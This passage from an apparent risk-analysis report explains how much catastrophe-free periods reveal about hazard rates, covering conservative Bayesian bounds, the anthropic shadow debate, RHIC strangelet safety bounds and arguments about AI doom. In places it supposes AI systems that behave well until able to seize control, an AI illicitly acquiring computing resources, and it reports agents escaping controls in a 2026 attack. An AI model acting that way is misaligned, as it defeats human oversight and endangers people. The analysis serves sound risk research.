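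A long record of success also supports weaker predictions than people might expect. Suppose we start with a flat prior and know only that a system has run for T hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another S hours without failing is T/(T + S). If S equals T, the chance is only 50%. To be 90% confident of ten more years without a failure, we would need 90 years without one.

Nobody knows that little about real software. In a discussion on a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues argues that their approach leaves out what engineers knew before the test, since companies take many precautions when they build a car. The researcher would rather ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had, but complains that people still claim great safety "based on seriously inadequate amounts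 of evidence".

Using prior knowledge is also difficult because experts can rarely justify a complete prior. An engineer might be able to defend being 90% sure that the failure rate is below a certain level, but have no good reason to choose one shape over another for the rest of the probability distribution. When nothing has failed, the answer can depend heavily on that choice.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, use conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The engineer states only the prior beliefs they can justify, and the method reports whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result after the failure-free period. They argue that this caution is necessary because engineers usually redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the earlier data obsolete. The record for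 the current design therefore contains only successes, and ordinary methods can be too optimistic about it.

In their later paper, Zhao and colleagues gave formulas for the worst case. Suppose someone is θ confident that the hazard rate is at most ε, and can't say anything about how high it might be otherwise. After T quiet years, for any T shorter than 1/ε, the average rate is less than

ε + [(1 − θ)/θ] × exp(εT − 1)/T

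The second term comes from the possibility that the person's main belief is wrong. That possibility adds most to the average if the rate is then roughly 1/T. If the rate were much higher, a catastrophe would probably have happened already, and if it were much lower, it would add less to the average.

Suppose a person is 90% sure that the hazard rate for epidemics is at most 0.3% a year. Before any quiet years, their expected rate could be arbitrarily high, because the remaining 10% of their probability could be on an enormous rate. After 1.6 quiet years, their expected rate must be below 2.9% a year. After ten it must be below 0.72%, and after fifty below 0.39%.

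The effect is much larger here than in most of the earlier examples because the person began with no upper limit on the rate of catastrophes. Most people could rule out several catastrophes a year without waiting, so they would learn less from a quiet period. The method can also be too pessimistic for choosing between policies. It always uses the worst prior that fits, which may lead a government to spend too much on one danger at the expense of others.

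The worst-case average in this example never falls below 0.3%, however long the quiet lasts, because one of the priors that fits the person's statement puts the whole 90% at exactly that rate, and quiet years can't shift any of it to lower rates. To justify a lower figure, the person would need a reason to believe the rate is well below 0.3%, such as evidence about how many people are able and willing to carry out an attack.

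## When even a long quiet period cannot count

Every waiting time calculated so far assumes that someone would be alive to record a catastrophe, and that the competing hypotheses give different probabilities of one happening during the wait. If either assumption is false, even a thousand more quiet years might not be enough to decide between the hypotheses.

### Events that leave no witnesses

Nobody can find a record of an event that killed everyone. People who look back at their own history will therefore never see one, however dangerous their world is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that historical records therefore understate the risk of the worst disasters. ("Anthropic" here means "to do with observers" and has no connection with the AI company.)

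Their example is a volcanic eruption so large that humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving it. Suppose the chance of such an eruption in a million years is 50%, and imagine 1,000 planets like ours. About 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50 have an eruption in their past. The survivors see a frequency of 9%, but the true chance was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. If P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance that humanity survives it, the true chance is higher than the survivors' figure by a factor of

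(1 − P + PQ) / Q

As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in probability estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe us out. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues against a popular version of the argument, which holds that surviving the Cold War is no evidence that the risk of nuclear extinction was low.

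The arithmetic is correct, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it doesn't justify the conclusion. The calculation derives what survivors will see from the true chance. We have to infer the true chance from what we see, which includes our own survival. Since people are less likely to survive in a dangerous world, being alive is some evidence that ours is safe.

The next table shows how this works for people who have found no eruption in the last million years. It compares an eruption chance of 50% with one of 10%.

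| | If the chance is 50% | If the chance is 10% | Likelihood ratio for the lower chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive | 55% | 91% | 1.65 |
| No eruption, given that people survived | 90.9% | 98.9% | 1.09 |
| People survive and there was no eruption | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |

Multiplying the 1.09 by the 1.65 for survival gives 1.8, the same answer as if we had ignored survivorship. Someone who takes survival for granted would use only the 1.09 and conclude that the quiet past provides almost no evidence.

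Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. Jill could have watched humanity die out, so our survival is clearly evidence for her. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. Thomas sees no reason for Jack to reach a different conclusion just because he couldn't have lived to see humanity die out.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point with two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at your head, pull the trigger and survive. Your survival is evidence that you picked the safer gun, so you would have reason to keep it for a second round. People who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about one in 1,000 for people who switch.

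A commenter on that post argued that the calculation has to take survival as given because we can only observe histories in which people survived, but later withdrew the argument. According to the post, the shadow could return if there are many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history, though it calls that choice arbitrary. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers still disagree about what people can infer from their own existence, but the case against the shadow looks strong.

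If Thomas is right, a long record of survival is very informative about natural dangers. Our species is about 200,000 years old. At a constant hazard rate, that record favours an extinction rate of one in 100 million a year over one of seven in 100,000 by about a million to 1. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* makes this kind of estimate, but it deliberately leaves out dangers that people create, and nearly all of those 200,000 years passed before anyone could build an AI model.

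The dispute hardly matters for the epidemics in this report's examples. Ćirković and colleagues apply their argument only to hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people leaves billions of people alive to observe it. Even if Q stood for one person's chance of surviving, it would be about 0.99999, and with P at 50% the survivors would underestimate the risk by less than one part in 100,000. For a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, the true chance would be only about 6% higher than the survivors' estimate.

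The dispute also makes little difference to estimates of human extinction risk when the quiet period is short. On Thomas's view, 1.6 quiet years would count against the hypothesis that AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction by 1.02 to 1, and on the other view they would not count against it at all.

### How much a bound depends on theory

Physicists have had to rely on quiet records to judge whether an experiment might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in the United States in 2000, some people worried that its collisions between gold nuclei could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might turn all the matter around it into more of the same. The safety reviewers pointed out that the Moon has survived about five billion years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

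Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, replied that observations alone cannot bound the risk. We also need a theory of which natural collisions are similar enough to the ones in the experiment. The reviewers' upper bound on the chance of catastrophe changes enormously depending on which collisions count as similar.

| Collisions on the Moon that are similar enough | Bound if lower-energy collisions count | Bound if only collisions at RHIC's energy count |
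|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei with iron | 1 in 500,000 | None |
| Gold-like nuclei with each other | None | None |

The last row matches the experiment most closely, but such collisions are too rare on the Moon to provide a useful bound. All the figures also depend on how fast a new strangelet would be moving, because a fast one might break up in the Moon's rock while a slow one in the collider survived.

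Kent argued that we can't be more confident in a bound than in the assumptions behind it. Suppose a bound of 1 in 50 billion depends on an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the assumption is wrong, the quiet record provides no evidence of safety, so the record alone can't justify an overall bound much below 1 in 1,000.

An upper bound on a risk is also not an estimate of it, as Kent (2003) stressed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. The real risk could be zero, and Kent thought it was zero if current physics is correct. But someone who relies only on the bound should ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were that high. Another group of physicists had used observations of exploding stars to get a bound of 1 in 50 million. With six billion people on Earth, a risk that high would mean 120 expected deaths.

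In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving even if the risk had been as high as the reviewers' bounds. By the rule of three, 95% confidence bounds would be about three times as high.

The reviewers had a reasonable answer. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they called the assumptions under which their bounds would fail "physically unmotivated", and noted that a danger is no more likely just because a bound doesn't cover it. Their main case for safety was theoretical, and later evidence strengthened it. According to the *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), measurements at RHIC counted strongly against the processes that people had thought might produce strangelets. The measurements also supported a theory on which strangelets become less likely at higher energies, so the more powerful Large Hadron Collider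 should be safer in this respect. Physicists learned this by studying how particles form, rather than from the Moon's continued survival, but they had to run RHIC to get the data.

The same problem affects bounds on the danger from AI. We can use the years since April 2025 to bound the hazard rate in 2028 only if the models and attackers of 2028 are similar enough to today's. More quiet years with today's models wouldn't show that they are, just as more collisions between iron nuclei wouldn't show that gold behaves like iron.

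### Theories that predict the same past

A quiet period may also provide no evidence even when there are plenty of witnesses. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that we can't infer from the record so far whether AI will end in disaster. It contrasts Nick Bostrom, who has compared building very advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who answered with a parable in which AI is an incoming asteroid.

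A theory that we are doomed and a theory that we are safe can both predict that the world would not have ended by now. When they do, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, so our survival so far should barely change anyone's odds. The essay argues that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't change this. It calls these probabilities of doom "non-canonical" because they depend on a person's starting framework. Estimates of asteroid risk don't depend on it, because astronomers come to agree as they measure more orbits.

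The essay's argument is correct for a theory of doom that predicts only quiet years before the doom. Suppose the theory holds that AI systems will behave well until they are able to take control of the world, then do so without warning, and that no model has that ability yet. Until one does, a quiet year is certain under both this theory and its rival, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 after any number of years. The theory also doesn't become less probable when the ability takes a long time to arrive, unlike a theory of a latent danger with an expected waiting time.

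A long quiet period can count against a theory that implies some danger every year. A thousand quiet years would favour an annual hazard rate of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by about 160,000 to 1. The two hypotheses predict different things, but the quiet so far is weak evidence because the period is short and the rates are low.

The essay also discusses existential catastrophe, which some people define as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody could confirm such a loss by watching for a limited time, because humanity might always recover later. This is a good reason to use countable events, such as epidemics above a certain size.

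One reader objected to the essay by arguing that aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor could still use physics to work out what would happen if one the size of the Moon were heading towards them. The reader thought the same was true of AI, since people argue about it using claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and everyday evidence bears on all of these. In the reader's view, a perfect reasoner should be able to settle the question with information we already have.

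The essay's author replied that the aliens agree about how meteors work, whereas people dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. More information helps only if the rival theories make different predictions about it, and unlimited computing power can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. The author conceded that some theories have predicted AI's progress better than others, but argued that people can replace the failed parts of a theory and keep their view about catastrophe.

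People can reply that a quiet period doesn't count against their theory, but this often leaves them with a weaker case. Suppose someone expected an epidemic because AI would soon turn novices into competent virologists, and a trial then finds that it doesn't. They need a new reason to expect the epidemic, and should be less confident until they have one. The reply works best for a theory that predicts catastrophe without predicting anything we can check beforehand. Few arguments about AI and biology are like that, because an attacker has to obtain materials, make a virus and release it, and each step can leave evidence.

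### Near misses and precursors

The essay's solution is for people with rival theories to agree on a precursor, an observable event that must come before the catastrophe. They would also have to agree beforehand whether seeing the precursor should make everyone more or less worried. One of the essay's examples is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources.

Near misses can serve the same purpose. Suppose, to use invented numbers, there are 20 near misses for every catastrophic epidemic. A hazard rate of 1.5% a year then implies 0.3 near misses a year, and a rate of 0.3% implies 0.06. Ten years without a near miss would favour the lower rate by 11 to 1, compared with 1.13 to 1 for ten years without a catastrophe. But the figure of 20 is a theoretical assumption, so Kent's warning applies. If the dangerous kind of attack rarely fails, there may be almost no near misses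 to count.

Near misses also provide evidence about dangers that would leave no survivors. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported that American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a false alarm. We can count incidents like this whether or not anyone would have survived the war they could have started.

People find it harder to agree on what a near miss means. In the essay's example, an AI model finds a large number of unknown software flaws. One person concludes that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it, and another that the shock will lead governments to regulate it in time. People could react either way to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents escaped and OpenAI then tightened its controls.

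Some of this disagreement disappears if we separate how dangerous AI was before the attack from how people responded to it. The attack was more likely if developers had poor control over their agents, so it is evidence that their control was poor. This is consistent with the view that the new controls made the following months safer.

A quiet period can test a hypothesis only if someone states in advance what we should expect to see, by when and with what probability. Panjabi's suggested warning sign, a person without advanced expertise using AI to solve laboratory problems that once required an expert, would be suitable. Suppose people agree that investigators have a 40% chance of confirming such a case by the end of 2028 if the capability is dangerous, and a 5% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts at even odds should be 89% confident of the danger if investigators confirm a case by then,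 and 39% confident if they don't. Using the experts' hazard rates, two years without a catastrophic epidemic would lower the same person's confidence only from 50% to 49.4%.

The forecast also has to specify how many people will be able to use the models and who will look for cases.

Someone who believes in a danger with no early signs can't make a forecast like this. They may still be right, but quiet years aren't evidence either way. They would need other evidence, such as experiments on whether AI models behave differently when they have reason to think nobody is checking.
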